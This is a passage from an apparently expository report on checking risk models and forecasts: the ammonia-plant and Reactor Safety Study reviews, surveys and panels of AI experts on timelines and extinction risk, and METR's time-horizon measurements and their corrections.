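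About ten years later, the ASSURANCE project gave seven teams from different European countries another ammonia store to analyse. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the results. The teams visited the plant, received the same documents and agreed on some assumptions. Six estimated how often particular accidents would happen, and the seventh counted how many independent failures each accident would require.

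| Accident | Lowest estimate per year | Highest estimate per year | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 |
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 |
| Lorry's tank bursts | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 |
| Refrigerated tank bursts | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 |
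| One of the 4-inch pipes breaks | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 12 |

Ordinary assumptions caused much of this spread. For the 10-inch pipe, one team counted 100 metres of pipe and assumed it was in use for 20 hours a year. Another counted 900 metres, assumed it was in use all year, and chose a failure rate per metre twice as high. Together these differences give a factor of 9 × 438 × 2, or about 7,900. The two teams' estimates, 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, differ by a factor of 8,500, so the three choices explain almost all of the gap. The team with the highest estimate counted only 10 metres of pipe, but it included damage from outside, which made up most of its total.

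Two teams took failure rates for the refrigerated tank from the same source but chose figures that differed by a factor of 50. One team assumed a tank with full containment, which makes a large release less likely. A reviewer who checked only that each figure had a citation would have accepted both.

The teams agreed more on which accidents were most important. All seven identified the main hazards, though their lists differed in detail. Four of the six teams that estimated frequencies ranked a failure of the ship's unloading arm as the most frequent accident. Lauridsen and colleagues report full agreement that a burst lorry tank was the least frequent, but in their table one team gave the 10-inch pipe a lower figure. The rankings still agree much more closely than the frequencies, probably because a team that uses high failure rates throughout raises all its estimates together.

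Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an earlier European exercise on system reliability, in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. If two teams' ranges don't overlap, at least one range must be wrong, so many of the teams had probably understated their uncertainty. A reviewer who sees only one team's model can't notice this.

A similar spread can occur when the teams have plenty of data. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams to use the same records to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to almost three times the odds. The analysts rated the quality of each other's methods, but these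 ratings didn't explain the differences in results. Peer reviewers could therefore have approved analyses that reached different conclusions.

### The review of the Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) used fault trees and event trees to estimate the risk from American nuclear power plants. Before it began, Stephen Hanauer of the Atomic Energy Commission wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The study took three years and cost millions of dollars, and the printed report was nearly a foot thick.

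In 1977, after complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed seven specialists under Harold Lewis to review the Reactor Safety Study. They included past critics, past defenders and people who had not been involved. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), they judged the general method sound but the statistics poor. They couldn't tell whether the estimated probability of a reactor core melting was too high or too low. They were sure that the study's claim to be accurate within a factor of 5 was too narrow a range, but they had no better figure.

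Their harshest criticism concerned dependence. The study needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the reactor, would all fail. One rod fails with probability 10⁻⁴, so if failures are independent, all three fail with probability 10⁻¹². In a second model, all the rods fail in 1% of the cases in which one does, which gives 10⁻⁶. The study had no good way to choose between these models, so it took their geometric mean:

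√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The ordinary mean would have been about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind", and thought the lower figure was absurd. Even the higher figure rested on an assumption. If the rods always failed together, the probability would be 10⁻⁴, which is the upper Fréchet bound. Lewis and colleagues thought the NRC's staff, who had kept defending the calculation, should have given it up long before.

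Other mistakes mattered less. The study assumed that nearly all its uncertain quantities were log-normal, meaning that each has a skewed distribution but its logarithm follows a bell curve. Some of the data didn't look log-normal at all, but Lewis and colleagues thought this would rarely cause an error of more than a factor of two or three. The study also added 10% of the probability in each category of accident to the neighbouring categories. Lewis and colleagues called this "plain wrong", but it raised the estimated risk only slightly. A list of errors is therefore not very useful unless the reviewer also works out how much each one changes the answer.

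The reviewers couldn't check everything, even with a year to work and full cooperation from the NRC. They often couldn't follow a calculation through the main report and its eleven appendices. They didn't verify the claim that all the omitted accident sequences together added little risk, though they had no reason to doubt it. Several specialists they asked about the human error estimates generally thought these were well done, but nobody had reviewed them in depth. The study examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to about a hundred without allowing for the extra uncertainty. Many of those reactors lacked an automatic pump trip that cut the probability of one type of core melt by a factor of ten.

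The evidence for the method was also weaker than it looked. The study defended fault trees with a graph of 50 comparisons in which predicted and observed failure rates agreed to within a factor of 4. Lewis and colleagues point out that the successful predictions were for simple systems such as meters and switches, where the failure rate of one component determined the result. These comparisons hardly tested whether a fault tree could combine many failures correctly.

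Earlier reviewers had also found problems, but the study team didn't always act on them. One company's reviewer counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and judged that 34 remained in the final version. The count came from a critic, but Lewis and colleagues agreed that the response to valid criticism had been weak. They also noted that much of the country's expertise was in the reactor industry, where people might hesitate to criticise the study.

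Competent reviewers can find the same problems in a model and still disagree about their combined effect. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electricity companies fund, had also reviewed the Reactor Safety Study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* describes general agreement on the issues, but EPRI thought the study had probably overstated the risk and could not have understated it by more than a factor of 4. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis repeated his group's view that there was no reason to think either overstatement or understatement more likely.

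In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's Executive Summary, which had compared nuclear accidents favourably with other dangers, and said it did not consider the estimate of overall risk reliable. Its staff could no longer base regulatory decisions mainly on the study's probabilities, but they could still use them to compare designs if they took the criticisms into account. The NRC also told staff to send the review to everyone known to have received the study. It kept the study's method and supported using it more widely.

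Lewis and colleagues had noted that the study identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, but that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after coolant escaped through a stuck valve and operators misunderstood what was happening. One accident can't validate a model, but in this case the study's ranking of dangers was useful even though its estimate of total risk was unreliable.

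### Reviewing a model while people build it

The Lewis review came about two years after the study's publication, when changing a basic assumption would have meant redoing much of the work. Seismologists later developed a process that involves reviewers from the start. In the 1980s, EPRI and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory both estimated earthquake hazards at nuclear sites in the eastern United States, and their results differed greatly for some of the same sites. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), led by Robert Budnitz, a former member of the Lewis group, investigated why. Its 1997 report concluded that many of the main pitfalls were in how analysts used experts, more than in the seismology.

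SSHAC studies have four levels of effort, and the two highest require a standing panel of reviewers who attend workshops. At the first workshop, the modelling team and outside specialists discuss which questions matter most and what data exist. At the second, scientists defend rival models and question each other. At the third, the team presents provisional results and a sensitivity analysis. The panel comments in writing throughout the study, and the team has to respond. At the end, the panel judges whether the team considered the full range of defensible views and justified its choices.

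A panel like this could have questioned the control-rod calculation before the rest of the Reactor Safety Study relied on it. But the largest SSHAC studies take years and cost millions of dollars. One for the central and eastern United States ran from 2008 to 2011. A model of AI would need a much faster version. Reviewers who work alongside a team for years may also find it hard to stay independent. Large earthquakes are too rare at any one site to test the estimates, so it is hard to tell how much the process improves accuracy.

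Touzet and colleagues compare risk modelling in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They find that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events that society considers unacceptable. Regulators in mature industries often require risk models that follow international standards. Touzet and colleagues think similar arrangements, including audits by independent experts, would suit AI, but nobody can yet give firm guarantees about AI systems whose internal workings they don't understand. They consider risk modelling part of the reason industries such as nuclear power and aviation became much safer. Their comparison can't separate the effect of audits from the effects of better engineering or experience of past accidents.

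### Structure, inputs and code

Code reviewers check whether a program calculates what its builders intended. This kind of review is the easiest to measure because researchers can plant errors in the code, and the results suggest that one careful reader isn't enough. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, recommends inspecting a model in modules small enough to check thoroughly, then testing the modules together. He also warns that many errors arise before anyone writes code, so reviewers should examine the specification as well. The arithmetic behind the control-rod figure of 10⁻⁹ was correct, so reviewers who checked only the code would have passed it.

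Inputs that describe facts are fairly easy to check. The operators of the ammonia plant could have told the teams how long a pipe was and how many hours a year it was in use. The main difficulty is getting modellers to list such assumptions, because a reader who sees only a final frequency can't tell that it assumes 20 hours of use. Inputs based on judgement are harder to check. The Lewis group had no measurement that could settle exactly how often all the control rods would fail together, so they recommended a range instead of a single number.

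A model's structure appears to be the hardest part to review, especially what the modeller left out. Lewis and colleagues could criticise the way the study combined two models of the control rods because the study described both. They couldn't be sure that it had included every important route to an accident, and one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could be confident enough of this for a system as complex as a nuclear plant. Omissions are even harder to rule out for AI. Jackson and colleagues note that engineers in industries such as nuclear power can clearly specify and limit the ways a system might fail, whereas general-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended environments.

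Researchers could measure how often reviewers notice structural errors by introducing them into an AI risk model that experts consider reasonable. They could remove a route to harm from some copies and a link between two steps from others, then give each copy to a different group of reviewers. The reviewers shouldn't know what kind of error to look for, and some should receive the unaltered model so that the researchers can also count false alarms.

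## Surveys and forecasting panels on AI

A large survey can test whether experts' probabilities are coherent, and whether they change with the wording of a question, before any outcomes are known. The surveys in this section asked AI researchers and practised forecasters about AI itself, unlike most of the elicitation experiments.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in California, has led four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third. The fourth was conducted in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers emailed 19,874 addresses, received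 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after excluding those from people invited by mistake.

The surveys cover two broad milestones. Machines reach "high-level machine intelligence" when they can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" when they can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both milestones are defined by what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The last two columns of the table give the year by which each milestone has a 50% chance of having been reached, according to the combined forecast.

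| Survey taken in | Replies | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

A low response rate would distort the results if people worried about AI were more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote, gives several reasons to doubt that this happened on a large scale in 2023. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, the researchers offered $50 to encourage replies, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. People who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave the same median risk of human extinction as everyone else. This is good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the median, though it can't show how the 85% who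 didn't respond would have answered. The researchers think the 2024 survey underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less at the conferences it sampled from.

### Turning answers into one curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit each person's three points with a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for quantities that can't be negative. They then average the probabilities from all the curves for each future year.

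A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. However, using curves that matched every answer exactly barely changed the combined forecast.

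The choice between a mean and a median matters much more. Suppose 60% of experts give full automation by 2080 a probability of 2%, and the other 40% give it 90%. The mean is about 37%, which is far from every expert's answer, and the median is 2%, which hides the large minority who answered 90%. The real answers about occupations for 2080 and 2100 had a similar split, with one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. Averaging years instead of probabilities would not work, because a few people give enormous numbers. When respondents were asked in how many years full automation of labor would be 50% likely, the median answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000.

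Adamczewski prefers to pool the questions about tasks and occupations and take the median, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. He is much surer that a summary should show the disagreement, since the middle half of experts gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for 2048. Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. Only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task, but when some were asked how likely this was within 20 years, about 30% of them gave a probability of at most 4% or at least 75%.

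### Asking for a year or for a probability

The 2023 survey randomly divided respondents into two groups. It gave one group three probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other group three periods and asked for probabilities. The table shows the median raw answers about machines that can do every task.

| Asked for years | | Asked for probabilities | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% likely within | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
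| 50% likely within | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% likely within | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

One group therefore gave the milestone a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, and the other gave it 30%. After the curve-fitting, the 50% date was 17 years away for people who gave years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities. The groups were large and randomly assigned, so the wording must have caused nearly all of this difference. Perhaps asking for the year of 90% likelihood suggests that the milestone is bound to arrive. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The headline year depends partly on that decision, and a survey that used only one form would have reported a very different date with no sign of a problem.

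### Every task, but not every occupation

Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. Anyone with coherent beliefs should therefore consider full automation of labor at least as likely as such machines by any given year, and should give it a 50% date that is no later. In all four surveys, however, the combined forecasts put the 50% date for full automation later, by 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024.

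The questions differ in ways that could explain part of the gap. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and name one they expect to be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people read the question as asking when employers will actually replace workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

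The definitions are easy to confuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect but describes the earlier milestone as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That definition comes from a different survey and is much easier to meet. If Grace and colleagues had used it, a long gap between the two milestones would have made sense.

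The answers also changed unevenly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. But for 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, so some change was reasonable. The narrower tasks were mostly expected within about ten years, which left less room for their dates to move earlier, but the broad forecasts moved much more even in proportion. A modeller using survey dates as inputs should probably use answers about narrow tasks where possible, and treat the broad dates as a range from the 2040s to the end of the century.

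### The risk of extinction

The most widely quoted result is the probability respondents gave that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In the 2024 survey, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When the researchers pooled this question with two variants, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

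The variants provide another check on coherence. One covers only disasters that result from people's inability to control AI, and the other covers only the next 100 years. Both are special cases of the general question, so neither should get a higher probability. But in 2023 the median answer was 5% for the general question and 10% for one of the variants.

Medians exaggerate such differences when people answer in round numbers. If 49% of respondents answer 10% or more and many of the rest answer 5%, the median can double when two in every hundred raise their answer from 5% to 10%. In 2023, the share who answered at least 10% was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question. The apparent doubling of the risk by 2024 could therefore reflect a fairly small shift in opinion.

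The format of the answer could greatly affect estimates of extinction risk. The AI Impacts FAQ mentions an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than other people's. AI Impacts replies that someone who has a millionth in mind would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. It also notes that only one experiment has found the effect, and that people who have thought most about the subject give numbers similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's. The rounding argument is weaker if respondents make up a number only when they read the question, because the scale they are shown may then strongly influence their answer.

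Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking the question this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. In another survey, more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main worry in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. The two results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud. But a researcher who hadn't considered extinction until the survey mentioned it probably doesn't have a settled probability for it.

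### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

If unstable answers come from a lack of thought, people should do better when they have months to think and argue with those who disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their strong records in forecasting tournaments. Participants forecast several risks to humanity, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other. The organisers paid them for persuading others.

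No one would be alive to reward a correct forecast of extinction in 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In some real settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, this has produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The method works if more effort brings people closer to the truth, so that each person can best predict the others' answers by estimating the truth. Where evidence is scarce, a participant might score better by guessing the group's prejudices.

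The AI experts' median probability of human extinction caused by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Debate hardly narrowed the gap, and according to the tournament's report, few people changed their minds, even among the most active. Discussion tends to help when participants know different facts, but after months of argument these two groups had heard much the same facts and still interpreted them differently.

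The superforecasters' views on timing also depended on how the milestone was defined. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance of existing by 2060. In a questionnaire after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour or transform the world to a comparable degree. The second milestone is more demanding, so the answers may be coherent, but the dates are hard to interpret without the definitions.

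### Looking for questions that would change a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute next looked for earlier events that would change people's minds, using a method called a conditional tree. A tree starts with a distant question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Experts suggest nearer events that bear on it, then estimate how likely each event is and how likely the catastrophe would be if the event did or didn't happen.

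A question is useful if learning its answer would change the forecast substantially, on average. If X is the catastrophe and C is the nearer event, one way to measure this is:

V = P(C) × (P(X | C) − P(X))² + P(not C) × (P(X | not C) − P(X))²

V is the amount by which a forecaster expects their Brier score on X to improve after learning whether C happened. Suppose the forecaster gives X a probability of 10%. If C has a 50% chance of happening, and would raise the forecast to 15% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't, V is 0.0025. A more alarming event would raise the forecast to 40% but has only a 1% chance of happening, so its V is about 0.0009. The first event is almost three times as informative, but learning whether it happened would improve the expected score by less than 3%, from 0.09 to 0.0875. A forecaster would need many such questions to learn much.

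The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that used a condition in this way. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up enough to fit the advances of 2018 to 2024 into two years. The median was 20% for AI experts and 8% for superforecasters. The forecasters' estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on projects that take a month. If one superforecaster held both the 8% and the 18%, they could give the condition a probability of at most 0.08 / 0.18, or 44%, because a higher probability would push the overall forecast above 8%. Asking for the conditional forecast therefore lets a reviewer check more of the person's beliefs.

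The institute also brought together people worried about AI and sceptics to look for the sources of their disagreement. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), by a former employee of the institute, describes the results. The study found some near-term questions that the groups' views depended on, and some agreement about longer-run harm from AI. But much of the disagreement came from fundamental differences in worldview. If that is right, news about AI over the next few years may change both groups' views without bringing them closer together.

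### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A single survey also can't show how people respond to events. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) therefore puts new questions to the same people about once a month. Its stated purpose is to track what experts and the public believe about AI, and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the second set of questions. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists, so the panel covers a much wider range of expertise than the AI Impacts surveys.

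Many of the questions concern the near future, so the organisers can later score the answers. For example, the experts' median forecast is that generative AI will assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the public's is 10%. A later section covers how accurate such forecasts have been.

The eighth set of questions, from spring 2026, returned to the long term and was the first to repeat a question from the first set. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 80% that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming most panelists do agree before 2100, the median forecast for the year they do so is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

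An expert who holds both median views gives such AI only a 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, chance of arriving by 2050, so it is a mistake to quote 2050 as the date by which experts expect it. That expert's 50% date is later, when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%.

The panel's answers also seem inconsistent with the AI Impacts results. Its milestone excludes mainly physical jobs, so it should be easier to reach than machines that can do every task, yet the panel's date is later than the 2024 survey's date of 2042 for such machines. This could be because the panelists are different people, or because they have to forecast when most of their colleagues will agree that the milestone has arrived, which could be later than when it arrives. Neither date can be used to check the other until someone asks the same people both questions.

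Forecasts of what a panel will say are easy to misreport. An early LEAP result gave 23% for a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as the scenario's probability. The panelists had instead predicted the share of the panel that would choose the scenario as the closest match. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose it would answer 23%, and might still think rapid progress has no chance of happening. An expert who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will would give the same answer. After readers objected, the institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*.

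### Should such numbers guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that governments should disregard probabilities of extinction from AI in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in 2024 and reissued in October 2026. They say a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept. Insurers can justify a probability with records of similar drivers, and astronomers can justify one for a large asteroid impact with physics and thousands of observed small impacts. For extinction from AI, they argue, there are no similar past events and no reliable theory, which leaves only personal judgement. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, came close to conceding this in September 2026. International Business Times' *Five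 Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that a 10% chance within a decade seems not unreasonable, and that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record doesn't justify trusting a forecaster's unexplained probabilities for rare events, because an ordinary record gives almost no evidence of skill at forecasting them. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two people forecast different events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better using a logarithmic score, and around a trillion using the Brier score.

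These huge numbers depend on the setup. If both people forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough with either score. If the comparison uses only events that both people put at 1% or less, about 1,000 are enough. Researchers could therefore detect a general habit of exaggerating small risks. But the essay's main point still holds, because a thousand resolved questions about floods or bankruptcies wouldn't show that someone can judge the risk of extinction from AI.

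Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, and Narayanan advises LEAP. In the new preface for Normal Tech, they say they don't think forecasters mean to mislead anyone. They object that vague fears get turned into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to rush or regulate a technology already depends on a guess about its benefits and harms. Grace also argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. A risk analyst quoted in the psychologist Gary Marcus's newsletter adds that the probability matters only in relation to a particular decision, so the analysis should start by finding the probability at which that decision would change.

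The tournament's figures show that a rough probability can be enough for some decisions. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. If the policy costs $10 billion, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.1%, and the median forecasts of both experts and superforecasters are higher than that. If it costs $1 trillion, the risk must be above 10%, and both medians are lower. The choice between the two forecasts matters only when the threshold falls between them. At a cost of $100 billion, for example, the threshold is 1%, so the experts' 3% supports the policy and the superforecasters' 0.38% doesn't. But the calculation also assumes that the policy removes a tenth of the risk, which is another guess and one the surveys didn't cover.

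Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments chose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. When such policies are sufficient, governments don't need a numerical estimate of the risk. But this approach doesn't settle whether to adopt a burdensome policy that helps only if the risk is large, and rejecting such a policy also assumes something about the risk.

Hickman replies that people who refuse to give probabilities still rely on them. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. Words are also a poor substitute for numbers because people disagree widely about what phrases like "very unlikely" mean. But numbers don't remove every misunderstanding. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the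 risk at only 15%. They would use that word only for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

One of Hickman's own examples shows why stated probabilities are easier to criticise. She imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise that estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. These numbers can't all be right, because the attack scenario alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million, to the overall risk. Hickman calls the increase tenfold, but it is a thousandfold. A tenfold increase, to one in 100,000, would have been coherent. If the sceptic had said only that the risk was negligible and that a cyberattack would be worrying, nobody could have found the mistake.

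Finding a contradiction doesn't show which number is wrong, and it requires several related probabilities from the same person, preferably with their reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning, and they dismiss surveys that report only combined figures. That is too harsh on the AI Impacts surveys, where varying the wording of questions exposed the contradictions described above. But a median of 10% from more than a thousand people has no single line of reasoning behind it for a critic to examine.

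## Outside checks of AI timeline models

A timeline model gives critics more to examine than a survey median does, because it comes with equations and often code. Several recent models also start from METR's measurements of time horizon. Outsiders can therefore check both the measurements and the models built on them.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's test suite contains about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research. The shortest take a skilled person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. An AI system usually attempts each task eight times, and METR fits this curve to its passes and failures:

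P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The probability is 1/2 when t equals h. Its graph against the logarithm of t is the S-shaped logistic curve that statisticians often use for yes/no results.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h / 4^(1/β). As of March 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about 12 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, which is about right for this system, the 80% horizon is 71 minutes. The curve then predicts a success rate of 98% on one-minute tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks.

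### One mistake and several debatable choices

In early 2026 METR found a mistake in this calculation. The fitting program chose h and β to make the observed results as probable as possible, but it also penalised larger values of β. This kind of penalty, called regularisation, can stop a curve from following random noise too closely, but here it made every curve too shallow. For the strongest AI systems, a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer, so their estimated horizons were too long. Removing the penalty lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

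METR then tested other choices it could reasonably have made. The table shows how each would change the results for recent AI systems.

| Choice | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Leave out the public tasks | Usually within 10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Mostly lower |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower | Less affected |
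| Correct for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible | Perhaps 20% higher, but anything from 0% to 50% is possible |

The choice of curve matters because of how the fit treats easy tasks. One failure on a task where the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success counts as much as ten results on tasks where it gave 50%. AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower and so changes its predictions for tasks of many hours. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this only improved its results. METR also checked how well each version predicted results on tasks outside the fit. The most accurate version used the same β for every AI system and gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

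About 15% of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained AI systems on them. Excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the system had memorised those research tasks. The few tasks probably had such a large effect because a horizon near the limit of what the suite can measure depends on very little data.

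The task lengths are uncertain too. METR times people completing each task, or uses a researcher's estimate if nobody completed it. The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only 5 of them. When METR compared estimates with measured times on other tasks, it found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated.

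To estimate how much error in the task lengths affects the horizons, METR added more random error to the lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. For example, if adding as much error again raised a horizon by half, removing the original error should lower it by a third. For Opus 4.6, this method gives an average reduction of 25% to 40%. The extrapolation is rough, because the added error made no difference in some simulations and more than doubled the horizon in others.

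METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these decisions. To estimate its effect, METR repeatedly draws random sets of tasks and attempts from its data and recalculates the horizon. The results often range from half the published figure to double it. This range covers only tasks like those in the suite. In METR's notes on the limits of the measure, one of its main authors writes that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight.

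The measured trend in AI time horizons depends on the tasks used. In January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 replaced a suite of 170 tasks. The change raised the estimated horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Because estimates rose for newer systems and fell for older ones, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Forecasts also depend on the period used to calculate the trend. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and a horizon of 167 hours, or a month of working time, was five doublings away. Those doublings would take 15 months at the rate since 2024 (89 days per doubling), but 32 months at the rate since 2019 (196 days).

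An error that affects only recent systems distorts a forecast more than one that affects all horizons equally. If every horizon is 20% too long, a forecast based on a four-month doubling time will be less than six weeks too early. But suppose horizons seem to have grown from one hour to five in a year, which is a doubling time of 157 days. If the five hours should have been 3.3, the doubling time is 210 days. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the long tasks lack measured human times.

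### Growth curves that agree about the past

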